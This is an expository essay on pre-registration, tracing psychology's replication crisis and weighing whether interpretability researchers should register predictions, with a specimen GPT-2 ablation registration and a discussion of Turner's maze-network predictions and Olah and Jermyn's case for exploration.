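# Exploratory and Confirmatory Research in Interpretability, and the Case for Pre-registration

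## What pre-registration is and why psychology adopted it

Interpretability researchers study the insides of trained neural networks, such as the language models behind chatbots, to work out how they produce their outputs. They usually form an idea about what some part of a network does, change that part to see what happens, then revise the idea and try again. Their papers then present the idea and the evidence together, and readers can seldom tell which came first.

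Pre-registration separates exploratory from confirmatory research. A researcher who pre-registers a study writes down the hypotheses, the methods and the rules for deciding whether each hypothesis has passed, and files a dated copy before seeing the results. Medical researchers have long registered clinical trials, and psychologists took up the practice in the 2010s, as evidence mounted that many of their published findings failed to replicate. Interpretability researchers disagree about whether to follow. Some want predictions on record before anyone runs the experiment, while others think the field still needs exploration far more than testing. Some doubt that anyone can clearly separate the two, and some would put the effort into other safeguards. Registered interpretability studies were very rare before 2026, when a number of preprints appeared with predictions that had been fixed in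 advance.

### Exploratory and confirmatory research

Exploratory research looks for patterns and produces hypotheses, with no prediction fixed beforehand. Confirmatory research tests a hypothesis, using an analysis, that the researcher fixed before seeing the results. *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields* (Lange, Wilcke and colleagues, 2025) compares definitions from fields including psychology, biology, clinical research and linguistics, and finds broad agreement. A confirmatory researcher has to state the hypothesis first and test it on data other than the data that suggested it. Exploratory researchers can vary the measure, subset or analysis freely, because any choice might reveal an unexpected pattern, but in a confirmatory test they have to fix these choices beforehand. Lange and colleagues do not rank either kind of research above the other,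 and they note that a single study can contain both.

Why the data have to be different is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a researcher wonders whether diet affects sleep and tests 20 foods, none of which has any effect at all. The usual test in psychology works at the 5% level, which means that it reports an effect in 5% of the cases where there is none. Such a report is a false positive. Each food therefore has a 95% chance of coming out, correctly, as irrelevant. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 20 foods do so is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, about 0.36, and the chance of at least one false positive is

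1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

Suppose cheese is the food that gives a significant result. If the researcher had chosen cheese in advance and tested nothing else, the risk of a spurious finding would have been 5%. If the researcher tested all 20 foods and chose cheese afterwards, the risk of at least one spurious finding was 64%. The cheese data are the same in both cases, and so is the p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if there were no effect. A reader who sees only the cheese result therefore cannot tell whether the other 19 foods were tested.

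If the researcher now recruits new sleepers and tests cheese alone, the risk of a false positive on that test is back to 5%. The first data set gave a reason to test cheese rather than bread, but it cannot also test cheese as rigorously as new data can. A statistical correction can also reduce the risk. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each food must pass at 0.25%, which brings the overall risk back to just under 5%. However, this makes real effects harder to detect. It also works only if somebody knows how many tests there were, and a researcher who browses the data and then tests whatever looks promising does not have that count.

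Philosophers have made the same point without statistics. Ronald Giere, whom Choi discusses in *Preregistration and Predictivism*, held that facts already built into a hypothesis provide no evidence for it, because they never had a chance of refuting it. Choi thinks that most philosophers of science reject this strong position. A milder version requires a severe test, meaning a test that the hypothesis would probably fail if it were false. The cheese hypothesis faces no such test on the data that produced it. The common remedy is to use held-out data, which the researcher does not look at while forming the hypothesis and uses only to test it.

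### How psychology came to the practice

Kerr (1998), in *HARKing*, named the practice of hypothesizing after the results are known. A researcher who HARKs finds a pattern, thinks of an explanation and writes the paper as though the explanation had come first. *The Costs of HARKing* likens this to a Texas sharpshooter who fires at a barn wall, paints targets around the bullet holes and then claims to be a good shot. Kerr presented survey data suggesting that at least some forms of HARKing were common and that researchers widely regarded them as improper. He suspected that HARKing did more harm than good but conceded that the question was open. Lange and colleagues note that hindsight bias can lead even honest researchers to HARK without realizing it.

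The warning had little visible effect on practice for more than a decade. Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn (2018) date the start of psychology's reform to a run of events between 2010 and 2012, first among them a 2011 article in a leading social psychology journal. In it, Daryl Bem reported nine experiments that seemed to show extrasensory perception. In one, students guessed the future position of erotic pictures correctly 53.1% of the time, where chance would give 50%, with a p-value of 0.01. Bem had used accepted methods, and many psychologists concluded that the methods were flawed. In the same period, a prominent case of serial fraud came to light and a survey of over 2,000 psychologists was published. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, summarize the survey as finding that 67% admitted to selective reporting.

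*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) gave the clearest demonstration of the problem, using a deliberately absurd result. It reported that students who listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger, by their own dates of birth, than students who listened to an instrumental track (p = 0.040). Every statement in the write-up was true, but it left out much of what the researchers had done. They had tested 34 students and reported only 20, because they dropped a third group who heard a children's song. They had checked the results after roughly every ten participants, with no fixed stopping point. They had also collected many other measures, including each student's opinion of Canadian quarterbacks. The effect also depended on adjusting for the age of the student's father, without which the p-value was 0.33.

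Simmons and colleagues used the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the decisions about data, measures and analysis that a researcher can still change after seeing results. To measure how much these decisions can raise the false-positive rate, they simulated 15,000 samples of pure noise for each of several situations and counted how often at least one analysis was significant at the 5% level.

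| Choice left open, in the simulations by Simmons and colleagues | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Two related outcome measures, tested separately and averaged | 9.5% |
| Adding 10 participants per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Adjusting for gender, or testing for an interaction with it | 11.7% |
| Keeping or dropping one of three conditions | 12.6% |
| All four together | 60.7% |

None of these four choices looks alarming on its own, but together they give a researcher a better than even chance of finding an effect where none exists. That is close to the result for the 20 foods, though few people who made these choices would have thought they were running dozens of tests.

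In 2011, Simmons and colleagues proposed disclosure as the remedy, not pre-registration. Authors would have to list every variable and condition, report results with and without exclusions and adjustments, and decide beforehand when to stop collecting data. The team considered a Bonferroni-style correction but rejected it because nobody could say how many degrees of freedom had contributed to a given finding.

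Wagenmakers and colleagues (2012) argued in *An Agenda for Purely Confirmatory Research* that psychologists almost never committed to an analysis before seeing the data, and that reviewers and readers had almost no way to judge how much an author had tuned the analysis to the result. They proposed that researchers register their analyses in advance and call only those analyses "confirmatory".

In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) explained why a p-value can mislead even when a researcher has run only one analysis, as many psychologists could truthfully say they had. Write *y* for the data, *φ* for the set of choices about exclusions, measures and comparisons, and *T* for the test result. In a registered study, the researcher computes *T*(*y*; *φ*), with *φ* settled in advance. A researcher on a fishing expedition computes *T* for many values of *φ* and reports the best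 result. Gelman and Loken thought that most researchers fall between the two and compute *T*(*y*; *φ*(*y*)). They run a single test, but the data helped to determine which one, and different data would have led to a different and equally reasonable test. A p-value depends on what would happen across all the data sets that might have occurred, so the tests the researcher would have run on other data matter as much as the one reported.

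Their best example is a pair of papers that *Psychological Science* published in the same year, both on how women's behaviour changes over the menstrual cycle. One team defined the fertile days as days 6 to 14 and compared them with all other days. The other used days 7 to 14, compared them with days 17 to 25, and left out the remaining days. Each team had a rationale for its choices, but neither had registered them. Both found significant results, one for all women and the other for a difference between single and married women. Gelman and Loken did not accuse anyone of cheating, and they came to regret using the terms "fishing" and "p-hacking" (searching through analyses for a significant p-value) because both suggest intent.

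They did not fully endorse registration either. In most of their own work, on elections and public opinion, they had found their most important hypotheses only by looking at the data, and new elections are infrequent. For fields where new data are easy to collect, they suggested running an exploratory experiment and then a confirmatory one with its own registered protocol. Nosek, Spies and Motyl had already done this. After finding a large, significant link between political attitudes and perceptual judgment, they held off publishing and repeated the study on a new sample with a fixed plan. The repeat had, by their own estimate, a better than 99% chance of detecting the effect, but it gave a p-value of 0.59.

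*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) tested how well results replicated across psychology. Its 270 contributors repeated 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three prominent journals, using the original materials where they could get them and asking the original authors to review each plan. Of the 100 original studies, 97 had reported a significant result. Only 35 of those 97 (36%) produced a significant result when repeated, while the collaboration would have expected about 89 if the original effects had all been real and accurately measured. The average effect was half its original size. About half of the results in cognitive psychology held up, compared with about a quarter in social psychology.

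Some of the 64% of original findings that did not reach significance on replication may still be true. A replication can miss a real effect or differ from the original in some way that matters, and a significance threshold is a crude measure of success. The replication teams themselves judged that 39% of the effects had replicated. The project also could not determine how much small samples, journals' preference for positive results and flexible analysis each contributed to the failures. Unlike most of the original studies, each replication had a protocol that its team publicly registered before running it. The collaboration also reported every completed result, so nobody could select only the favorable ones.

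By 2018, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, who ran the Beatles experiment, had changed their minds about disclosure. In a paper that year, they recalled that almost no psychologists registered their studies in 2010. Now the three did so routinely and could see no argument against it for anyone who collects new data. Registration lets researchers show that they planned an odd-looking adjustment in advance, whereas disclosing it afterward still requires readers to trust them.

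### What a registration contains

*Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* lists three essentials: a design and analysis plan specified in advance, a copy in a repository where others can find it before the outcomes are known, and a report of every planned analysis. Registrations range from short forms to full research protocols. AsPredicted, a website that Simmons and colleagues launched in December 2015, uses a short form with eight questions. They cover whether any data exist already, the main question or hypothesis, the outcome and how the researcher will measure it, the conditions, the exact analyses, the rules for excluding observations, the sample size, and anything else the researcher wants to record.

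A registration does not have to contain a prediction. Simmons and colleagues consider the plan the essential part, and a researcher may pose a question and specify exactly how the study will answer it. A study can also register a prediction without an analysis plan. Ledgerwood (2018), in *The preregistration revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses*, argued that the two serve different purposes. A registered prediction makes it possible to show publicly that a theory is wrong, while a registered analysis plan keeps the false-positive rate at the test's stated level.

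Pre-registrations for AI research need some extra fields. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) provides a template for behavioural experiments on language models. The researcher specifies the exact model version, the settings that control randomness, the full text of every prompt, and how refused or garbled answers will be handled. The researcher also reports any pilot tests, including how many prompts they tried, on which models, and whether the results shaped the hypothesis. Psychologists usually register before they recruit anyone, but a language model is available at any time for a few pennies, so a researcher may have tested it hundreds of times before writing the plan.

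Most researchers file the document with an independent registry, which dates and stores it. OSF Registries accepts studies from any discipline and holds more than 100,000 public registrations, by Vaccaro's count. ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000, holds over half a million entries. On AsPredicted, a registration stays private until the researchers release it, so that competitors cannot take the idea, and the researchers can show reviewers an anonymous version. Programmers can use a rougher equivalent called a frozen commit, a version-control record of the predictions and pass criteria that the researcher saves before running the test. This takes almost no effort, but a commit that stays on the researcher's own machine is weaker evidence than a registry entry because the researcher can alter the date.

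Researchers may depart from the plan if they say so. The usual practice is to report the planned analysis, describe what changed and why, and label any additional analysis as exploratory. Readers can then check the paper against the registration, if the registration is specific enough. Some departures improve a study, for instance when the planned test rests on an assumption that the data violate, and *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* warns that rigid adherence can lock a researcher into a faulty plan. The problem is unreported departures, and Choi cites evidence that departures of some kind are common.

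### Registered Reports

A Registered Report is a journal article whose question, hypotheses and methods are peer reviewed before the authors have any results. Reviewers can ask for a better control or a larger sample while there is still time to provide one. If the plan satisfies them, the journal gives an in-principle acceptance, and the authors collect the data only after that. The reviewers then check that the finished study followed the plan, and the journal publishes it regardless of the results. With an ordinary registration, nobody has to read the plan before the study is over, and nobody has promised to publish the results.

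Journals prefer positive results, and a researcher who registers a study and finds nothing can still leave it unpublished. Registered Reports address this problem because the journal decides whether to publish before the results exist. Choi finds the evidence that Registered Reports restrain selective publication and flexible analysis more convincing than the evidence for registration alone.

### The methods of interpretability

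A language model that works properly will assign a high probability to "Paris" as the next word after "The capital of France is". The model turns each word into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which updates them. The numbers at any intermediate point are the model's activations. Researchers have several methods for studying how the model gets from "France" to "Paris".

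A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. A researcher might record the activations at the tenth layer for many sentences about France and Italy, then train the probe to tell the two countries apart. If the probe succeeds on sentences it was not trained on, the information is present at that layer, although the model may not use it.

Ablation tests whether a network uses a component. The researcher removes the component, or overwrites its output with zeros or an average value, and checks whether "Paris" becomes less likely.

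In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on "The capital of Italy is", saves the activations from one component, and copies them into the same place while the model runs on "The capital of France is". If the model then answers "Rome", that component carried the identity of the country.

Steering changes a model's output by adding a direction to its activations or subtracting one. For example, subtracting the average activations for sentences about France from those for sentences about Italy gives a direction, and adding enough of it may push the model's answer towards "Rome".

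A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks the activations into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. The researcher then looks at what each feature responds to, and might find one that is active mostly on text about France.

A circuit is a set of network components that a researcher proposes as the mechanism for a given behaviour. Here it might consist of some components that move the country's identity from the word "France" to the end of the sentence, and others that map the country to its capital.

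All of these methods leave choices to the researcher. For a single ablation, the researcher chooses the sentences, the component, the replacement value and the size of the drop that counts as an effect. Attention heads are the components that move information between words, and a small model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 144 to try. If none of them had anything to do with capitals, and the researcher tested each by ablation at the 5% level, about seven would still appear to matter. To register the ablation, the researcher would write down the head, the sentences, the replacement value and the required drop before running it.

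## The case for registering interpretability predictions in advance

The argument for registration builds on an older complaint that researchers describe neural networks in terms too vague to test. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) blamed an over-reliance on intuition and saw a shortage of specific, falsifiable hypotheses as the main obstacle. In their view, vivid images made the problem worse because they make people feel they understand a network, whether or not the images represent it faithfully. They also argued that researchers too often failed to check that their methods detected something the network depends on, quantify their findings, or test with human subjects whether their explanations helped.

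They drew these lessons from two lines of work that had gone wrong. One was saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a network's decision. In many cases, the maps hardly changed when researchers randomized the network's weights. The other was research on single neurons. One influential study found a neuron in a language model whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, but when other researchers removed the neuron, the network could still detect sentiment almost as well.

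### From a vague claim to a strong one

Leavitt and Morcos showed what they wanted by rewriting one hypothesis about feature-selective neurons three times. These neurons are more active for one kind of input, such as images that contain curves, than for others.

- **Very weak:** "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function." (A DNN is a deep neural network.) No experiment could refute this, because nobody has said what it would mean for the neurons not to be the foundation.
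- **Weak:** If selectivity is important, researchers should find selective neurons. This could turn out false, but finding a few such neurons means little. Some would turn up by chance, and the network might not use them.
- **Average:** If the network needs selectivity to reach its best accuracy, ablating selective neurons should lower its accuracy. Now there is an experiment and a predicted result.
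- **Strong:** Ablating a curve-selective neuron should lower accuracy on images of round objects, and by more the more selective the neuron is. There is also a rival hypothesis. The network may represent curves mainly as a direction, a pattern of activity spread over many neurons, in which case removing that direction should do more damage than removing single neurons.

The strong version is much better than the first, mainly because it adds a rival explanation. Seeing accuracy fall after ablating curve neurons is informative, but a researcher who also removes the direction can find out which of the two the network relies on more.

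None of this requires registration, and Leavitt and Morcos do not ask for it. They mention researcher degrees of freedom only when they warn against judging visualizations by eye. A researcher could run the ablations first, then write the strong hypothesis to fit the results, and still follow all their recommendations.

Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, go further and call for severe tests, meaning methods that are likely to reveal when a proposed mechanism is absent. Their running example is the recall of facts such as the capital of France. One hypothesis is that certain middle layers work like a lookup table, in which one set of weights detects "France" and the next set adds things associated with France, including Paris. Finding weights that respond to "France" gives this some support,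 but Vilas and colleagues would first want to know whether an untrained network gives the same result and whether another plausible mechanism would produce it. They also suggest trying the method on a system whose design the researcher already knows, to see whether it can reject a false account.

Researchers located facts in the middle layers of a GPT model, and it seemed to follow that changing those layers was the way to edit the facts. Later work found that locating a fact this way did not reliably show where to edit it. Vilas and colleagues suspect that the original researchers had found a component that mattered but misdescribed what it did.

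### What registration adds

Whether a hypothesis is falsifiable depends only on what it claims, but the severity of a test also depends on how the researcher arrived at it, which finished papers seldom describe.

Take the strong hypothesis about curve neurons. It does not settle how to measure selectivity, which layer to examine, or what to put in place of an ablated neuron's activation. Suppose a researcher considers two measures of selectivity, three layers and two replacement values. That makes 12 possible analyses, each of them a reasonable test. If selectivity made no difference and the analyses were independent, the calculation used for the 20 foods would put the chance of at least one false positive at

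1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46.

Analyses of the same network overlap, so the true figure would be lower, though it is hard to say by how much. The published paper would contain one analysis and a hypothesis that is as falsifiable as before. In a registration, the researcher names one of the 12 analyses in advance, or names all 12 and explains how to combine them.

Registration also makes researchers decide in advance what counts as failure. The prediction "accuracy should fall" is falsifiable, but almost any ablation lowers accuracy a little, and a researcher who has just spent a month on a circuit is likely to accept a small drop as confirmation. If the registered plan requires a drop of at least 2%, a drop of 0.1% counts as a failed prediction.

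Registration cannot improve a hypothesis. Anyone can register the claim that selective neurons are the foundation of network function, even though no result would count against it. Registration is therefore worth having only once a researcher has met the demands of Leavitt and Morcos and of Vilas and colleagues.

### A specimen registration

Leavitt and Morcos wrote their strong hypothesis for image recognition, but it can be adapted to language models by using sentences about France instead of images with curves. The registration below is an invented example for GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

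| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | To predict words in sentences about France, the model relies on single neurons that are selective for France. |
| Rival hypothesis | The model relies more on a direction spread across many neurons. |
| Model checkpoint | GPT-2 small, public release, identified by the hash of its file (a fingerprint that changes if the file does). |
| Prompts | 400 sentences about France and 400 about other countries, each cut off before its last word. Full list attached. Half of each set is for measuring selectivity, and the other half is for the ablations only. |
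| Components | 300 of the 3,072 neurons in the feed-forward part of layer 6, evenly spaced in a ranking by selectivity. Selectivity is the gap between a neuron's average activation on the two sets, divided by its standard deviation. |
| Type of ablation | Replace the activation of one neuron at a time with its average over the selectivity sentences. For the rival, do the same to the activation along the direction that separates the averages of the two sets. |
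| Measure | The fall in the log-probability of the correct last word on France sentences, minus the fall on the other sentences. |
| Controls | The same ablations on a copy of the model with random weights, and the removal of 100 random directions from the real model. |
| Pass threshold | Single neurons: a rank correlation of at least 0.3 between selectivity and the measure, and at least 0.2 above the random copy. Direction: a larger fall than for any of the 300 neurons and for at least 95 of the 100 random directions. |
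| Failure | Anything below these thresholds. A few neurons with large effects do not rescue the first hypothesis. If both hypotheses fail, the paper says so. |
| Exclusions | Sentences whose correct last word is not among the intact model's ten likeliest. |
| Pilot runs | One trial of the code on 20 sentences about Italy, none of them in the attached list. |

The thresholds are arbitrary. Another researcher might find a correlation of 0.3 too lenient and ask for 0.4, but nobody chose 0.3 to suit the result. The original hypothesis was about accuracy, but the measure here is different because removing one neuron out of thousands seldom changes the model's first choice of word, so accuracy would probably miss most of the effect. Vilas and colleagues prompted the comparison with a random copy. If selectivity predicted damage equally well in an untrained network, the correlation would have nothing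 to do with how the trained model handles France.

A failed prediction would be only partly informative. Leavitt and Morcos point out that ablation tests a network that was trained with the neuron in place, so it cannot show whether the network needed to learn selective neurons at all. To study that, they had trained networks with a penalty on selectivity, and these networks did about as well without selective neurons, and sometimes better. Neurons can also duplicate one another, in which case removing any one of them has little effect. A researcher whose prediction failed in layer 6 could reasonably suspect either duplication or the wrong layer, and look at layer 7 next. That would be exploration, and any correlation found there would have to be confirmed on new sentences.

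### Proposals for registering AI research

The explicit calls for registration come mostly from people who work on other kinds of AI research. In *Preregistering NLP research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) cover natural language processing (NLP), the study of programs that handle human language. They searched the field's main archive and found only four papers that mentioned pre-registration, two of which shared a registration of their own. They drew up a list of questions for each type of paper. For experiments, they add parameter settings and data splits to the usual questions about hypotheses, measures and analysis. Researchers trying to reproduce an earlier result would state what would count as success or failure and how large a margin of error to allow.

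The questions that van Miltenburg and colleagues propose for error analysis may be the most useful ones for interpretability. Researchers who build a language system often read through its mistakes and publish a few examples. Under the proposal, they would first write down which errors they expect, how many outputs they will read and how they will choose them. Interpretability researchers do something similar when they browse the features of a sparse autoencoder and describe the ones that make sense. They could register how many features they will sample and what criteria a feature must meet to count as interpretable, even if they have no idea what they will find.

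The meaning of "in advance" is less clear when the data are already public, as with the standard datasets NLP researchers use to test their systems. Van Miltenburg and colleagues answer that the system's output is usually what matters, so researchers can still register if the outputs and scores do not yet exist, but should disclose how well they know the data. The same reasoning applies to a published network, whose weights are public but where the effect of a given ablation on a given set of prompts is unknown until somebody runs it. However, a researcher may be able to run it in seconds before registering and leave no public trace. Van Miltenburg and colleagues concede that registration cannot stop a dishonest researcher from "registering" a finished study, and that at some point researchers have to trust each other.

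In *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, Aaron Scher considered a registry for safety research, which would presumably include much of interpretability. Researchers would submit a protocol to the database, and a linked journal would guarantee publication, as with a Registered Report. Guaranteed publication would keep researchers from repeating each other's failures. Scher also thought automated researchers might one day read thousands of small negative results that no human would have time to read.

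Scher then concluded that the database "doesn't seem like a very good idea." A failed experiment is evidence against a technique only if the people who ran it were competent, so somebody would have to review the entries, and the best reviewers probably have more valuable work to do. Some safety research is private, and some is dangerous to publish. If a researcher had registered a dangerous study, publishing it could do harm, and withdrawing it would reveal information. Writing up negative results also takes time, and few people may read them. Scher preferred cheaper measures, such as small grants for writing up negative results and public encouragement from well-known researchers. Most of Scher's objections are to the journal and the database, and they are much weaker against attaching a dated list of predictions to a paper.

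In *Reproducibility*, Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) discuss registration in the context of AI governance. They worry that policymakers cannot tell sound AI research from unsound, and that companies can exploit the confusion. By their count, the number of papers in information and computer science grew by 72% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 20% in psychology. They call a registration mandate "a viable avenue" if publishers and reviewers agree to it, alongside larger samples and the publication of negative results. They acknowledge that researchers who register their work report more stress and longer projects, though most of these researchers still recommend it.

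Their argument is about AI research in general, and they leave the design of the mandate open. One of their main cases, a 2010 economics paper on public debt, also gives their argument little support. Governments cited the paper in support of austerity, but its findings turned out to rest on missing data and calculation errors. Open data would have exposed these mistakes sooner, but registration probably would not have. A mandate for interpretability would also have to exempt exploratory papers, or researchers would have to invent predictions for work that has none.

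### Vaccaro's template and the objections to it

The most detailed proposal is Vaccaro's template for behavioural experiments on language models, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. Such experiments can reasonably be set up in a huge number of ways. In a simulation of one psychological effect, the result ranged from clearly positive to negative depending on the set-up.

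The template has entries for models, prompts and pilot runs, and it requires researchers to declare that they have not started collecting data. Those who want to show that a result holds across several models must list all the models beforehand and report the results for every one. Vaccaro observes that a planned test of three models gives much better evidence than testing six and reporting only the three that worked. The template also allows plans that depend on early results, as long as researchers register the rule in advance. For example, a researcher might write that if the model gets fewer than 20% of the pilot questions right, the prompts will include more context.

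Vaccaro replies to six objections, and most of them arise for interpretability too.

Horton and colleagues, economists who use language models as stand-ins for people, questioned what registration could add when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro answers that registration matters most for cheap experiments, because a researcher can try hundreds of set-ups and keep the one that works. Registries of reviews and meta-analyses have wide support, even though reanalyzing published studies costs almost nothing. Vaccaro's answer seems right for interpretability, where a single script can ablate every attention head in a small model in minutes.

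Another objection is that researchers can explore freely and then register only the version that worked. Vaccaro's reply relies on the disclosure of pilot runs. Researchers could still lie, but they would have to do so in a dated document, and shared logs and code might expose them. This is the weakest of the six replies, at least for interpretability. Anyone can run an open model privately, with no provider or participants to keep a record, so readers have only the researcher's word for how many pilots there were. Even an honest researcher might struggle to count them. Someone who has spent weeks plotting activations in a notebook has run hundreds of small tests, probably without thinking of them as tests. The disclosure would have to cover the layers, components and metrics the researcher had already looked at, which are harder to list than a set of prompts.

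Some critics say that registration is tied to significance tests. Vaccaro responds that researchers can just as well register an estimate, an error measure or a level of performance on held-out data, which matters for interpretability because many of its papers contain no p-values. Other critics fear that registration would stifle chance discoveries, and Vaccaro replies that researchers may report anything they find if they label it as unplanned. Vaccaro agrees with those who say that any single registered set-up is arbitrary, and suggests registering a range of models and prompts together with a rule for combining the results. An interpretability researcher could do the same with several ablation methods.

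The last objection is that machine-learning researchers already share their code, so anyone can check a result by running it again. Vaccaro replies that the code reproduces only the final experiment. It omits the prompts and models that the researcher tried and dropped. Reviewers rarely have time to look for alternatives, but the researcher already knows about the dropped attempts and can simply write them down.

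Vaccaro wants conferences to ask authors whether they registered a study and, if not, why not. This request would suit interpretability with little change, because "this work is exploratory" is a good answer. The template would need new fields for the component, the layer, the type of ablation and the required effect size, much as in the example above.

### Predictions about a maze-solving network

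Alex Turner's team tried something close to registration in 2023. They studied a small network that steers a mouse through a maze towards a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese had always been in the top-right part of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right instead. The team wanted to know what happened inside the network when the two routes diverged.

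In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* (2023), Turner (TurnTrout) explained that each team member had recorded predictions throughout the project to guard against hindsight bias. After the first phase of experiments was finished, but before publishing the results, he posted a list of questions and invited readers to answer them with probabilities. He asked, for example, whether a probe halfway through the network could locate the cheese with more than 70% accuracy, and whether the team could send the mouse to a range of chosen places, in at least 75% of random mazes, by editing a small share of the activations by hand. One reader gave a 75% probability that the second task was impossible, and another gave 15%. Turner also promised to publish the results whether or not they were impressive.

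Turner, Grietzer, Mini and colleagues published the results on 11 March 2023 in *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*. One of Turner's predictions seemed to have come true. Before the project began, he had proposed checking whether the mouse's behavior depends on its straight-line distance to the cheese as well as the number of steps to reach it. Only the number of steps would matter to an agent that simply tried to reach the cheese soon. Turner expected straight-line distance to matter too because of shard theory, his view that training gives a network several competing drives that different situations activate. The team fitted a statistical model to data from thousands of mazes, and straight-line distance had the predicted effect even after they controlled for the number of steps. They included this finding in the post's summary.

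The evidence for an effect of straight-line distance did not hold up well. In a follow-up that April, Peli Grietzer, who did the team's statistics, reported that the two kinds of distance were so closely correlated that it was hard to separate their effects. Leaving out straight-line distance lowered the model's accuracy by less than one percentage point, and in a second batch of 10,000 runs it made no difference. The team now called the evidence weak, and Turner said that he would no longer make it a headline result. The team had also predicted that the mouse would be less drawn to the cheese when it faced the choice far from the top-right corner, but in the first analysis it appeared to be more drawn to it. Grietzer concluded that this was a statistical artefact.

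Turner was so excited to try the most striking experiment that he ran it without writing down a forecast. The team had noticed that one set of activations, channel 55, was high wherever the cheese was, and he suspected that raising an activation somewhere else in the channel would send the mouse there. The edit often worked. The mouse followed the edited activation reliably in the upper half of one maze and less well in the lower half, and in one of three mazes picked at random it hardly responded. But the team had not measured how often the edit succeeded across mazes, so the post had no figure to compare with the readers' forecasts about 75% of mazes.

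Another test shows why a pass threshold would have been useful. The team believed that 11 channels passed the cheese's location, and no other information, to the rest of the network. If so, replacing their activations with those from a different maze with the cheese in the same place should not change the mouse's behavior. The table shows the average change in the probabilities of the mouse's moves over 30 mazes.

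| Channels swapped, in the test by Turner and colleagues | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a different place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 "cheese" channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese channels made more difference when the cheese had moved, as the hypothesis implies. But swapping them also changed behaviour when the cheese had not moved, and by more than swapping the other channels did. Turner found the figures weaker than he would have expected if the hypothesis were true. The team suggested it had probably picked unusually influential channels, and still considered the results, especially the visual ones, "pretty good evidence". They may well be right, but nobody had said beforehand what size of change would count against the hypothesis, so 0.88% could be taken as evidence for or against it.

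Turner also kept a dated record of how his opinions changed. Early in the project, he put a 60% chance on simple arithmetic on activations being able to alter a language model's values without retraining. He lowered this to 35% on 4 March, after similar edits failed in the maze, and raised it to 65% five days later, after further results. He has since judged the idea correct and called it his most successful prediction.

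This took little effort and was more than almost anyone else in interpretability was doing, but it was not pre-registration. The team kept its predictions private while it ran the experiments, and it promised to post its own answers in a retrospective. The readers' questions were public, but by then the first phase was over. The predictions also had no analysis plan. Grietzer tried 11 ways of measuring distance and settled on the ones that held up best, which is a sensible way to explore, but those measures could easily have done best by chance.

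A reader who commented on Turner's list of questions pointed out that someone whose forecast turns out wrong can usually explain the error away and keep the assumption behind it. The reader suggested writing two forecasts, one assuming the assumption holds and one assuming it does not. For the straight-line prediction, Turner could have written that he would count it against shard theory if the number of steps explained the mouse's choices equally well.

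## The case for putting exploration first

Turner's team could write down predictions because it began with a theory of what drives a network's behaviour. Many interpretability researchers begin with a network and a vague question, and would have to invent a hypothesis to register one. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn argue that this is normal in a young science. They think interpretability researchers should rely on qualitative results, such as a close look at what a single feature responds to, more than people trained in older fields are used to. They don't object to measurement where it is appropriate, but they worry that researchers adopt the habits of mature fields before they know what to measure.

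### A field that cannot yet list its hypotheses

When physicists test general relativity against a rival such as Chern–Simons gravity, they know both theories well and have good reason to think the truth lies among the few they are testing. They can then look for a single quantity on which the theories disagree. Olah and Jermyn argue, however, that interpretability researchers do not yet know which hypotheses to consider. Even the idea that a model consists of features is open to dispute. A physicist in the 1800s trying to explain how the Sun produces its energy would have missed the right answer, because nuclear physics did not exist. Such a physicist could have pre-registered a test of burning against gravitational contraction, followed the plan exactly, and still accepted a false theory.

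*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neurons in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Some respond to curves, which researchers might have predicted. Others, called "high-low frequency detectors", respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth texture on the other. The team had not expected these and was confused by them at first. They seem to help the network find the boundaries of objects, especially against a blurred background. A pre-registered study of curve neurons would not have included these detectors in its plan, although the researchers could still have reported them as an unplanned finding.

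Olah and Jermyn next argue that a single number can miss patterns that matter in exploratory research. Anscombe's quartet is a set of four small data sets with the same mean, standard deviation and correlation. When plotted, one is an ordinary cloud of points, another is a smooth curve, and a third is a straight line with one stray point. One number may be enough to choose between two known hypotheses, but a researcher who doesn't yet know what the hypotheses are would learn very little from the correlation and would notice the curve at once in a plot.

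A metric can also measure the wrong thing. Olah and Jermyn describe researchers who define a metric, announce that it corresponds to an interesting property, and then measure it carefully. They call this "Cargo-Cult Science", Richard Feynman's name for work that has the form of science but not the substance. They include a mistake by their own team, which got promising summary statistics when it tried tanh regularization for training sparse autoencoders. The team realized that the statistics were misleading only when it later inspected the features themselves.

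This part of the case counts most against registration. If the team had registered a threshold for those statistics, the technique might well have passed, and the registration would have made a wrong conclusion look more secure. The invented GPT-2 registration in the previous section has a similar weakness, because it judges a neuron's selectivity by average activations. A neuron that responds only to French wine would score low, even though it never responds to any other country, because most sentences about France do not mention wine. A researcher would probably discover this by reading the sentences that activate the neuron, but by then the measure would already be registered, and changing it would mean departing from the plan.

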